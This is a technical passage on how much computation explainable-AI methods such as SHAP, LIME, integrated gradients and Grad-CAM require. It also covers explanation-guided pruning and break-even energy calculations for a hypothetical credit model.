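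φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, and the sum covers every subset S of the features other than i. |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the model's expected output when only those features are known. The factorial fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i.

In an invented example, a credit model uses only three features: the length of the loan, the account balance and the credit history.

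| Known features | Expected risk |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Length | 50% |
| Balance | 44% |
| History | 24% |
| Length and balance | 72% |
| Length and history | 40% |
| Balance and history | 36% |
| All three | 60% |

The length of the loan comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third. It comes second, after the balance, in a sixth of them, and second, after the history, in the remaining sixth. Its score is therefore:

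1/3 × (50 − 30) + 1/6 × (72 − 44) + 1/6 × (40 − 24) + 1/3 × (60 − 36) = 22

The same calculation gives 17 for the balance and −9 for the history. The three scores add up to 30, the difference between the applicant's risk and the average.

The arithmetic is easy, but filling in the table takes a lot of computation. Each feature is either known or unknown, so M features have 2^M subsets, and every extra feature doubles the number of rows. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, 20 have about a million, and 30 have about 1.07 billion.

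Most rows also take more than one evaluation. Few models accept a missing value, so the program usually fills in the unknown features with values from other applications, called background rows, and averages the outputs. With 100 background rows, an exact explanation of 30 features takes about 107 billion evaluations. At a million evaluations a second, explaining one loan decision would take about 30 hours.

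### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates the same scores from a sample of the subsets. For each sampled subset, it keeps the applicant's values for the known features, fills in the rest from each background row, runs the model and averages the outputs. It then fits a weighted linear regression to the averages, and the regression's coefficients are the estimated scores.

By default, the current documentation for the SHAP package for Python sets the number of samples at 2M + 2,048. With 30 features and 100 background rows, one explanation takes:

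2 × 30 + 2,048 = 2,108 samples

2,108 × 100 = 210,800 model evaluations

KernelSHAP estimates the scores from only about two in every million subsets, so the computer that took 30 hours to compute the exact scores would finish in about a fifth of a second.

Using 100 background rows is common but not a default, and the documentation leaves the choice to the user. It suggests the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference value or a statistical summary of the data for larger ones. With a single reference value, the same explanation would take only 2,108 evaluations.

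Defaults vary between versions. The GPU version from RAPIDS, a collection of data science software, also uses 2M + 2,048 samples. The *kernelshap* package for the programming language R uses 200 background rows and calculates exact scores for up to eight features. With eight features, this takes about 51,000 evaluations (256 subsets times 200 rows). Two analysts who both report using KernelSHAP "with default settings" may therefore have done very different amounts of computing.

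Sampling isn't always necessary. The loan applications in Cau and Spano's experiment had 11 features and so only 2,048 subsets, fewer than the 2,070 samples the Python package takes by default. But since version 0.47.0, the package has selected only the ten most important features by default, so a user who wants scores for all 11 has to change that setting.

### TreeSHAP

Lundberg and colleagues introduced a much faster method for decision trees, TreeSHAP, which goes through each tree once instead of once for every subset of features. At each branch, it tracks the share of subsets that would send the applicant each way. It does so separately for each subset size, because the formula weights them differently. If a feature is unknown, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. The scores from the individual trees add up to the scores for the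 whole model.

The running time of the direct method grows in proportion to T × L × 2^M, where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves (end points) in any tree, and M is the number of features. TreeSHAP's running time grows in proportion to T × L × D², where D is the maximum depth, and does not depend directly on M. For 1,000 trees of depth 10, each with up to 1,024 leaves, TreeSHAP takes roughly 100 million steps. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 such trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. The direct method would have had to consider 2^100 subsets of features, a number with 31 digits.

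TreeSHAP still needs far more computation than making a prediction does. A prediction follows one path through each tree, which takes about 10,000 steps in this example, so the explanation takes roughly 10,000 times as many. Mitchell, Frank and Holmes (2020) note in *GPUTreeShap* that computing SHAP scores can take longer than training the model.

### LIME, gradients and counterfactual search

By default, the standard Python package for LIME runs the model being explained on 5,000 altered versions of a table row. Fitting the simple model afterwards takes little time. For images, LIME hides and reveals whole patches rather than single pixels, which keeps the number of features manageable.

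Integrated gradients is an attribution method for neural networks. It moves in small steps from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real input, and measures at each step how sensitive the output is to each feature. Siddique, Khalil and Hoque (2025), in *ApproXAI*, give the formula:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). The derivative, or gradient, is the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes. A program replaces the integral with a sum over, say, 50 steps. Each step takes a forward pass, which is an ordinary prediction, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients for all features at once. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so 50 steps take about as much as 150 predictions. The number of steps can stay the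 same whether the input has 30 features or is a colour image with 150,000 values. The method doesn't work for decision trees, because their output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) takes even less computation, but it works only for image networks built from layers of filters, each of which responds to a particular pattern. It makes one forward pass, then a backward pass to one of the last layers to measure how much each filter mattered for the answer. It adds up the filters' responses, weighted by how much each filter mattered, and drops the negative values, which gives a coarse map of the important regions. The explanation takes no more computation than about three predictions.

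The amount of computation a counterfactual search needs varies. A typical program proposes altered loan applications, runs the model on them, keeps the most promising and repeats. If it tried 50 candidates in each of 200 rounds, it would run the model 10,000 times. It might find a counterfactual in the first round if a slightly shorter loan is enough to reverse the decision, or it might finish all 200 rounds without finding one. Looking for several counterfactuals that differ from one another, as Cau and Spano did, makes the search harder.

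| Method | Approximate cost of one explanation | What raises the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 107 billion evaluations (30 features, 100 background rows) | Each extra feature doubles it |
| KernelSHAP | 210,800 evaluations (same case) | More samples, more background rows |
| TreeSHAP | 100 million simple steps (1,000 trees of depth 10) | More trees, more leaves, deeper trees |
| LIME | 5,000 evaluations | More altered versions |
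| Integrated gradients | 50 forward and 50 backward passes | More steps |
| Grad-CAM | One forward pass and one partial backward pass | A larger network |
| Counterfactual search | Often thousands of evaluations | More candidates, more rounds, more counterfactuals |

### Measured times

Kuszewska and Charytanowicz (2026), in *Comparative analysis of interpretable artificial intelligence methods*, timed three of these methods on images and two on tabular data. The table shows the time they report for one explanation, in seconds.

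| Data | Grad-CAM | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (images) | 0.16 | 15.7 | 24.2 |
| Brain scans (images) | 0.47 | 43.7 | 28.3 |
| Wheat grains (images) | 0.11 | 5.8 | 13.1 |
| Iris flowers (table) | – | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Wine quality (table) | – | 0.24 | 3.0 |
| Wheat grains (table) | – | 0.14 | 0.72 |

Grad-CAM was 50 to 150 times as fast as the other two methods on images, as expected from the counts. LIME was 5 to 13 times as fast as SHAP on tables. Kuszewska and Charytanowicz don't describe their hardware or the number of samples, so the ratios are more useful than the times in seconds, though they too would change with different settings.

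The slower methods did not always give more faithful explanations. Kuszewska and Charytanowicz also scored how well each explanation reflected the model's decision, with 1 as the best possible score. Grad-CAM, the fastest method, scored highest on the brain scans (0.95, compared with 0.80 for SHAP and 0.78 for LIME), so a hospital that chose it for similar scans would apparently not have got less faithful explanations. SHAP scored highest on the other two sets of images.

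### When exact scores are out of reach

TreeSHAP avoids the exponential growth for trees. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) showed that whether similar shortcuts exist for other models depends on both the model and the data. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if a program can solve it in polynomial time, which means the time grows like the square or cube of the problem's size, for example, rather than doubling with every extra feature.

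Van den Broeck and colleagues first assumed that the features are independent, so that an applicant's income can't be used to predict the size of the loan. They proved that computing SHAP scores is then as hard as computing the model's average output. Both computations are tractable for linear regression, decision trees and random forests.

Computing the explanation is #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks built from the same S-shaped function. This means it is at least as hard as counting the ways to colour the points of a graph with three colours so that no two linked points match. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems, and most experts doubt one exists.

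The result for logistic regression is surprising because the model is so simple. A linear regression's average output is its output for the average applicant, which takes one evaluation to compute. Logistic regression uses an S-shaped curve to turn a weighted sum into a probability, so the average probability can differ from the probability for the average applicant. Exact scores for the weighted sum itself are still easy to compute, though a loan officer may find them harder to interpret than scores for the probability.

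Real features are rarely independent, which makes the problem harder. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that exact scores can be intractable even for a model that just repeats one of its features, if that feature influences all the others. Exact scores are also #P-hard to compute when the probabilities come directly from a data set. TreeSHAP therefore can't be solving the original problem exactly. It is fast because it handles unknown features in a simpler way, weighting each branch by the share of training examples that took it.

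*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extended these results to other definitions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in unknown features. Conditional SHAP, which Van den Broeck and colleagues studied, uses values that tend to occur with those of the known features. Interventional SHAP draws values without regard to the known features, and baseline SHAP takes them from a single reference case.

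For single trees, linear regression and groups of trees that predict a number, interventional and baseline SHAP are tractable even when features depend on one another, but conditional SHAP is not. Marzouk and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP typically compute the interventional version. However, this version may test the model on applicants who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

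SHAP scores for some models remain hard to compute even under the easier definitions. Marzouk and colleagues found that computing them for groups of trees that decide by majority vote is intractable in many settings where it is tractable for groups that average their outputs. For several kinds of neural network, even baseline SHAP is intractable. These results describe how the work grows in the worst case. They don't rule out exact scores for a small network with ten inputs, but they mean that anyone who explains a large network with SHAP has to accept an approximation.

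### Fewer samples and learned explainers

The simplest way to save computation is to take fewer samples. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a quarter of the samples gives about twice the error. If two features have similar scores, their order may change from one run to the next with fewer samples, and an applicant who asked twice could get two different main reasons for the same refusal.

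Using fewer background rows saves just as much computation but has a different drawback. Going from 100 rows to ten reduces KernelSHAP's computation tenfold, but the scores then compare the applicant with a smaller and perhaps less typical group. More samples can't correct this, because they would still use the smaller group.

Another approach is to train a second model to produce the explanations. FastSHAP, which Neil Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a neural network to estimate the Shapley values of any input in a single forward pass. This moves computation from each explanation to the training, which has to be repeated whenever the original model changes. The estimates also contain errors, which may be largest for unusual applicants, and decisions about them may most need an explanation.

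Some developers instead train a tree model to imitate a more complex one and then apply TreeSHAP to the imitation. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) cites several examples. The scores are quick to compute, but they describe the imitation. If it agrees with the original on 95% of applications, the scores for the other 5% explain decisions that the original model didn't make.

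### Faster hardware and algorithms for trees

Mitchell and colleagues adapted TreeSHAP to run on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once. Their program splits each tree into its paths and processes many paths and applicants in parallel. With 10,000 rows to explain, one GPU was 13 to 19 times as fast as 40 processor cores for medium and large models. It was little or no faster for small models, because starting the GPU took as long as the time it saved. For one medium model, the processor cores were faster for fewer than about 180 rows. A bank that explains applications one at a time would gain nothing from the GPU on a model of that size.

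For large batches, eight GPUs explained 1.2 million rows a second for the same medium model, compared with about 7,000 for the 40 cores. With a single GPU, the time to score interactions between pairs of features in 200 rows fell from six hours to one minute in the most extreme case. Part of that gain came from skipping pairs that never occur on the same path rather than from the hardware.

Wettenstein and colleagues improved the method itself. They use the fact that a Shapley value is the area under a curve:

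φᵢ = ∫₀¹ B(p) dp

B(p) is the average effect of adding feature i when each of the other features is known with probability p. For a decision tree, B(p) is a polynomial, so a standard technique can find the area under it from its height at a few well-chosen points. Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight points were enough for results as precise as the computer's usual number format allows, even for very deep trees. Because the number of points doesn't have to grow with depth, this method avoids the extra computation that TreeSHAP needs for deep trees.

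On 12 test models, the new method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on ordinary processors, and 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as the earlier GPU program. The version for ordinary processors is now part of XGBoost, a popular program for building tree models, so users will get faster explanations without changing their code.

*QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes a GPU method that was even faster in 17 of 18 tests, by an average factor of about 5.5. In each case, the new method's developers ran the comparison themselves, as is usual in this research.

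Using real background rows instead of TreeSHAP's shortcut can take far more computation. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, describe background rows as the most accurate of the three common ways to handle unknown features. The SHAP package compares every row it explains with every background row, so explaining three million rows with five million background rows takes 15 trillion comparisons. Nadel and Wettenstein's method, WOODELF, summarises the background data first, so its running time grows with the sum of the two row counts instead of their product. It explained all three million rows in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a GPU, while the best earlier method took 44 minutes.

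*WOODELF-HD* (2026) extends the method to deeper trees. It estimates that the SHAP package would take several days on a large background set even for shallow trees, though this figure is scaled up from a test with only ten background rows.

### Small devices

Computing an explanation takes energy on top of what the prediction uses, and cameras, sensors and similar devices have little to spare. Siddique and colleagues propose saving energy with multiplication circuits that make small, controlled errors. Their system, XAIedge, rewrites several XAI methods as operations on large tables of numbers and sets how much error to allow at each stage. They report that it is twice as energy-efficient as existing accelerators for explanations, with comparable accuracy.

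Halving the computation is useful for integrated gradients, where the number of steps is fixed. It matters less for exact Shapley values, because the algorithm that Siddique and colleagues describe goes through every subset of the features, so adding one feature would double the computation again.

Designers can also build one network that outputs both the prediction and the feature scores. The two tasks then share most of the computation, so the explanation adds very little. But the scores, like FastSHAP's estimates, are learned outputs, so developers still need to check them against a slower method.

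### Language models

A language model can explain its own answer in writing, and longer explanations take more computation. The model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each new token takes another pass through the model. Providers usually charge several times more for an output token than for an input token, because the model can process many input tokens at once but has to generate output tokens one at a time.

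Suppose a model reads a loan application of 2,000 tokens and gives a verdict of ten tokens, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. The total price equals that of 2,050 input tokens. An explanation of 200 tokens adds the price of another 1,000, so the total rises by about half even though the output is 21 times as long. For a model that already writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, another 200 add little to the price. That reasoning can't be relied on as an explanation, though, because Chen, Benton and colleagues found that it often leaves out what changed the answer.

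When a language model describes the output of a much smaller model, writing the description can take the most computation. A common rule of thumb is that each token takes about two arithmetic operations for every parameter (adjustable number) the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters would need about 60 trillion operations to write 300 tokens. Computing the SHAP scores for the 1,000 trees took roughly 100 million steps. These steps and operations aren't strictly comparable, but writing the description evidently takes hundreds of thousands of times as much computation as producing the scores.

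Attributing a language model's answer to parts of its prompt takes extra passes through the model. A program can remove one part at a time and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. This takes 20 extra passes for a prompt with 20 paragraphs, or 1,000 to test 1,000 tokens. Exact Shapley values for the 20 paragraphs would take about a million passes. The SHAP package can hide parts of a text and group related features, which reduces the computation but gives a less detailed result. Integrated gradients takes fewer passes than testing every token, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell online access to their models seldom provide.

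Researchers also try to explain language models by breaking down their internal activity. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity as a combination of a few patterns out of many thousands. Ideally, each pattern corresponds to something people can recognise, such as a mention of debt.

Most of the computation happens before the first explanation. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that training Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, took about 15% as much computation as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Applying a trained autoencoder to a new prompt takes much less. But people or other language models still have to work out what the patterns it finds mean, and a new model generally needs new autoencoders.

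### Cost per explanation and total cost

A method that is slow for one explanation may still be affordable if few decisions need one, and a fast method may be expensive if it requires a lot of preparation:

total cost = one-off cost + number of explanations × cost per explanation

Suppose a bank makes a million decisions a day, and each explanation takes three seconds, about as long as SHAP took for one wine in Kuszewska and Charytanowicz's test. Explaining every decision would take one computer 35 days, so the bank would need 35 computers to keep up. Explaining 1% of the decisions would take one computer a little over eight hours, so it could run overnight. With a tree model like the one Mitchell and colleagues tested, 40 processor cores could explain all one million decisions in under two and a half minutes.

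Whether 1% is enough depends on who needs the explanations. A random sample may be enough for an auditor who wants to know how the model generally behaves. A bank that has to give every refused applicant a reason will need many more. It could compute explanations only on request, but the saving might be modest. In Tatasciore and colleagues' first experiment, students asked for more detail on about four missions in ten.

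The one-off computation matters most for learned explainers and sparse autoencoders. If training a learned explainer took as much computation as 100,000 KernelSHAP explanations, a bank that explained 10,000 decisions a day would save that much computation in a little over ten days, assuming each new explanation took almost none. A bank that explained 100 a day would need nearly three years, and would probably have replaced the credit model by then.

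Running the explanations overnight lets the bank use computers that would otherwise be idle and creates the large batches that GPUs handle best, but it takes the same number of evaluations. This works for audits and for letters that go out the next day. A radiologist who wants to see the explanation while the scan is on the screen needs a method that is fast for a single image, such as Grad-CAM, even if she asks about only a few scans.

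## When explanations save computation

A post-hoc explanation may help engineers build a model that needs less computation for later predictions, though it can't reduce the computation for the prediction it explains. Engineers could drop inputs that the explanations show to be unimportant, remove the parts of a neural network that contribute least to its output, or replace a large model with one that people can read directly.

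Using explanations to shrink a model is worthwhile only if it saves more computation than explaining and retraining use, and more than ordinary ways of shrinking the model would save.

### Dropping inputs

If a bank retrains the credit model without the four of its 11 inputs that have SHAP scores close to zero, the computation it saves depends on the kind of model. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, so it needs 36% fewer multiplications. A small neural network that feeds the 11 inputs through two layers of 100 units has 11,200 connections, and dropping four inputs removes only 400 of them. A random forest may save almost nothing, because each prediction still follows one path through every tree, and the trees seldom used those four inputs. The bank may save more by no longer collecting the data for those inputs.

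Low scores can also be misleading. If salary and total income carry nearly the same information, the model may rely partly on each, so both look unimportant. An engineer who drops both removes information the model needs.

Engineers can already choose inputs without SHAP. In recursive feature elimination, a program trains the model, drops the least important input, and repeats. The program usually reads each input's importance directly from the trained model, which takes almost no extra computation.

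*The Cost of Understanding* (Jean-Quartier, Bein and colleagues, 2023) studied the energy use of three models combined with either explanations or feature reduction. One model classified cancers, one predicted buildings' heating and cooling needs, and one detected objects in images. According to the notes on the paper's code, *XAI for Sustainable ML*, the researchers compared SHAP with feature reduction and calculated the energy consumed with a program called CodeCarbon.

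*The Cost of Understanding* reports one set of scores for the models with and without SHAP, since computing SHAP values doesn't change a model's predictions. Feature elimination raised the cancer classification score from 78.4% to 79.3% and left the others unchanged, including the error for buildings, which was identical to three decimal places. The program may have dropped only inputs that the model ignored, or none at all. In either case, there was little or no saving to measure.

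A reviewer of *The Cost of Understanding* concluded that explainability can help reduce energy use. This comparison can't show that, because it treated SHAP and feature reduction as alternatives. SHAP added to the energy use of an unchanged model, and any saving in later predictions came from the models with fewer inputs. A proper test would retrain each model on the inputs that SHAP ranked highest, then compare the energy used by SHAP and retraining with the energy saved in later predictions. It would do the same for recursive feature elimination, which has to train the model several times.

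In *Integrating Explainable AI for Energy Efficient Open Radio Access Networks*, Malakalapalli, Gudepu and colleagues (2025) address a different kind of energy use, the power consumed by mobile base stations. An open radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to base stations, built so that equipment from different companies can work together. Malakalapalli and colleagues trained three tree-based models to predict a base station's power consumption, then used SHAP and LIME to find which measurements influenced the predictions. Airtime (how long the station spends transmitting) and the amount of data waiting to be sent were among the most important.

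This study is about the energy that the base station uses, not the energy that the AI uses. The experiments did not drop any inputs, measure the energy that SHAP and LIME consumed, or test whether an operator could save power by acting on the explanations. Malakalapalli and colleagues cite a figure that radio access networks account for over 75% of the energy that mobile operators' networks use, so the potential savings are large. But attributions don't show what would happen if an operator changed something. In one model, more transmission errors went with lower predicted power consumption, but an operator wouldn't add errors to save power because they would corrupt customers' data.

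The two methods also gave different results. With the random forest, LIME linked a longer queue of waiting data to higher power consumption in the case it explained, while SHAP linked it to lower consumption overall. An engineer who used such scores to choose which inputs to keep could end up with a different model depending on the method.

### Removing parts of a neural network

Pruning removes parts of a trained network. The simplest method removes the weights closest to zero, which requires no explanation of the network and hardly any computation. But this method can remove a small weight that matters because it carries a strong signal, and keep a large one that does nothing because the unit feeding it always outputs zero.

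Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, used an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead. LRP starts with the network's output and passes it backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed it:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢ × wᵢⱼ ÷ zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activity of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j, zⱼ is the total input to unit j, and Rⱼ is the relevance already assigned to unit j. If unit j has a relevance of 6 and receives inputs of 2 and 1, the two units that sent them get relevances of 4 and 2. A program does this for a set of reference examples, adds up or averages each unit's relevance across the examples, and removes the units with the least. Each example takes one forward and one backward pass.

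Yeom and colleagues pruned image networks by removing 5% of their filters at a time and retraining after each step. They compared LRP with three other criteria: the size of the weights, the gradient, and a Taylor criterion, which uses the gradient to estimate how much removing a filter would change the network's error. The table shows accuracy after pruning and, in brackets, the number of operations needed per image, in billions.

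| Network and task | Filters removed | Unpruned | Weight size | Taylor | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes | 55% | 88.6% (15.5) | 82.1% (8.0) | 83.0% (4.7) | 84.0% (6.9) |
| VGG-16, flowers | 70% | 82.3% (15.5) | 71.8% (5.5) | 72.1% (2.4) | 74.6% (4.5) |
| ResNet-50, scenes | 55% | 88.3% (4.1) | 80.2% (3.2) | 80.3% (2.5) | 85.4% (3.0) |
| ResNet-50, cats and dogs | 60% | 98.4% (4.1) | 97.0% (3.0) | 96.3% (2.4) | 98.0% (2.9) |

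LRP preserved the most accuracy in all four cases, but the Taylor criterion left networks that needed less computation. On the flower images, the network pruned by LRP was 2.5 points more accurate than the one pruned by the Taylor criterion but needed nearly twice as many operations. LRP tended to remove filters near the output, while the Taylor and gradient criteria removed more of those near the input. Filters near the input usually take more computation because they scan a larger image.

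Comparing networks with the same number of filters therefore doesn't show which method saves more computation. An engineer could remove fewer filters with the Taylor criterion, so that the network needs as much computation as the LRP version, and perhaps get the same accuracy. The Taylor criterion also resembles a simple attribution method, which blurs the distinction between it and LRP. Only pruning by weight size clearly involves no explanation, and LRP beat it on both accuracy and computation in these four cases.

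LRP had a much larger advantage when Yeom and colleagues did not retrain the networks. They took networks trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object and pruned them to distinguish only cats from dogs, using ten images of each. Accuracy stayed close to 100% with LRP as they removed more filters, but fell significantly with the other criteria. When they pruned the networks to recognise three randomly chosen kinds of object, LRP's lead over the Taylor criterion reached 62 percentage points on one network but no more than 10 on another.

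This is the best evidence that an explanation method can save computation, because it also avoids the retraining. However, a network built for 1,000 kinds of object has far more capacity than it needs for two or three, so the result is weaker evidence about a model that still has to do everything it was trained for.

### Pruning language models

Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, tested LRP as a way to prune language models that had to keep their general abilities. They removed half the weights from the main layers of three models without retraining them. They compared LRP with pruning by weight size and with Wanda, a method introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023). Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals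 that reach it. It needs only forward passes and doesn't trace how a weight affects the model's output. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of test questions.

| Pruning method | TinyLlama | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 59.7% | 63.9% |
| Weight size | 41.4% | 51.3% | 38.8% |
| Wanda | 45.5% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| LRP | 44.7% | 54.7% | 55.2% |

Models pruned with LRP lost 4 to 9 percentage points of accuracy and did much better than models pruned by weight size. But Wanda did slightly better than LRP on all three models with less computation, so a company that wanted a smaller general-purpose model would have had no reason to use LRP. If Hatefi and colleagues had compared LRP only with pruning by weight size, explanations would have seemed to make a large difference.

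With far more reference examples, LRP did overtake Wanda on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text (lower is better). On TinyLlama, Wanda reached 11.52 with 128 examples, and LRP reached 11.35 with 8,192. LRP used 64 times as many examples and also needed a backward pass for each, so it took roughly 190 times as much computation for a very small improvement.

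Hatefi and colleagues found LRP more useful for removing specific behaviour. Removing 100 neurons from a small language model, about 0.3% of the neurons in the targeted layers, made its responses to provocative prompts less toxic without harming its general performance. This may be worth doing, but removing so few neurons saves hardly any computation.

Other explanation-based methods have done better against ordinary pruning. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) reports that scoring neurons by their contribution to a particular task beat other pruning methods in most cases. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a method that switches off one attention head (a component that relates different parts of the text) at a time and measures how much worse the model gets at reasoning problems.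 The largest reported gain over Wanda, with 20% of the weights removed, was on one set of science questions, where accuracy was 61% higher in relative terms (for example, 48% instead of 30%). The testing takes a lot of computation, since a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has to work through the problems 1,024 times, once without each head.

Pruning by these scores can also remove the wrong weights. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) examined models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Pruning them according to what mattered for the final answer ruined their accuracy on reasoning problems but barely changed their perplexity. An engineer who checked only perplexity would have missed the loss of accuracy.

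### Fewer weights do not always mean faster predictions

Removing half the weights doesn't halve the time or energy that a prediction takes. Yeom and colleagues removed whole filters, which makes the network's tables of numbers smaller, so any computer has less to calculate. Hatefi and colleagues set individual weights to zero wherever they were in the network, and an ordinary chip still multiplies by those zeros. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that getting the full savings in storage and computation from such irregular patterns requires specialised hardware.

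A compromise is to remove exactly two of every four neighbouring weights, a regular pattern that some chips can use to run faster. *A Survey on Model Compression for Large Language Models* (2023) lists speed-ups of 1.24 to 2 times for this pattern. But the pattern restricts which weights can be removed, so the model gets worse. In one 7-billion-parameter model, Wanda raised perplexity from 5.68 to 7.26 when it could remove any half of the weights in each row, and to 11.53 when it had to remove two of every four.

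Hatefi and colleagues measured accuracy and perplexity, not time or energy. Their results therefore show how much engineers can remove from a model, but not how much computation this would save.

### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for inherently interpretable models in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her main concern was that post-hoc explanations aren't faithful to the original model. She argued that they must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. She also argued that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income.

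One of Rudin's examples was predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again. Three if-then rules based on age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that may use more than 130 pieces of information. She also gave a general reason to expect such results. When data are noisy, so many different models fit them about equally well that at least one is likely to be simple.

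Broader evidence supports part of this argument. In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues compared methods on 45 tabular data sets and found that tree-based models generally beat neural networks on data sets of about 10,000 rows. But the best models combined many trees, so people can't read them. In 2025, TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, outperformed well-tuned tree models on data sets of up to 10,000 rows, so a large model can still be more accurate on tables. Abdul and colleagues found that the accuracy gap varies between data sets, so a bank has to test how much accuracy a readable model would lose on its own data.

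A readable model takes very little computation, but almost all of the saving over a large language model comes from its smaller size, not its interpretability. Suppose a bank uses a language model with 100 billion parameters to judge loan applications of 2,000 tokens each. By the usual rule of thumb, processing one application takes about 400 trillion operations. A decision tree that checks four conditions takes four steps. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 takes about 10,000 steps, so the bank would get nearly all of the saving from a model that nobody can read.

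Using an interpretable model saves more computation if every decision needs an explanation. TreeSHAP takes roughly 100 million steps to explain one prediction from the 1,000 trees, while the short tree needs no separate explanation.

Finding the best short tree can take a lot of computation, though. Suppose the program can choose from 30 yes-or-no questions and never repeats one along the same path. A tree that asks three questions of every applicant contains seven questions in total, and the number of possible trees is:

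30 × 29² × 28⁴ ≈ 15.5 billion

With a fourth question, the number rises to about 4 × 10²¹. Standard programs avoid this search by choosing the best question at each branch without looking ahead. They score at most 416 candidate questions for the four-question tree but may miss the best combination. Programs that guarantee the best tree save time by ruling out whole groups of trees at once, but the search can still grow exponentially. Hayden McTavish, Rudin and colleagues showed in 2022 that guesses taken from a more complex model could make this search much faster. An engineer may therefore have to train a black-box model first to quickly find a readable tree that can replace it.

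Images and text are harder still. A single pixel means nothing, so a short list of rules about pixels can't identify a tumour. Rudin and her colleagues have built image networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts of training images, such as the head of a particular bird. People can inspect those comparisons, but the network still needs the usual layers of filters to make them, so it saves no computation. A readable list of word weights can sort reviews into positive and negative but can't summarise a contract.

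### The break-even point

Suppose, with invented figures, that a prediction takes 1.0 joule of energy. Engineers spend 90,000 joules on explaining the model and retraining a smaller version, which takes 0.7 joules per prediction. The number of predictions needed to recover that energy is:

break-even point = one-off energy ÷ energy saved per prediction

90,000 ÷ (1.0 − 0.7) = 300,000

The saving starts after 300,000 predictions. A bank that makes a million a day reaches that number in just over seven hours, while one that makes 100 a day needs more than eight years. If the second bank retrains the model every year and repeats the explanations each time, it never reaches that number before the next retraining. The amounts of energy are also tiny, since 90,000 joules would power a 10-watt light bulb for two and a half hours. Such savings matter mainly for devices that run on batteries and for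 models that are much larger or make far more predictions.

The calculation changes if the bank also starts to give explanations to users. If each takes 50 model evaluations, it uses 50 × 0.7 = 35 joules, as much as the smaller model saves over about 117 predictions. The share of predictions that the bank can explain before the running saving disappears is:

0.3 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.86%

If the bank explains more than that share of predictions, the smaller model uses more energy than the original did without explanations, and the bank never recovers the 90,000 joules. Explaining a smaller share still delays the break-even point. At 0.5%, the average saving falls from 0.3 to 0.125 joules per prediction, and the bank needs 720,000 predictions to break even. With LIME's default of 5,000 evaluations, explaining one prediction in about 11,700 would use up the whole saving.

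This calculation assumes that the bank gave no explanations before. If it already explained the same share of predictions with the original model, shrinking the model saves more energy than calculated, because each explanation now takes 35 joules instead of 50.

The fairest comparison is with ordinary pruning. If pruning also reduced the energy per prediction to 0.7 joules but took only 10,000 joules to carry out, it would break even after about 33,000 predictions. The explanation-based method would never make up the extra 80,000 joules it takes, because both models would use the same energy per prediction. If the explanations instead allowed engineers to reduce that energy to 0.65 joules, each prediction would save another 0.05 joules, and the method would make up the difference after 1.6 million predictions.
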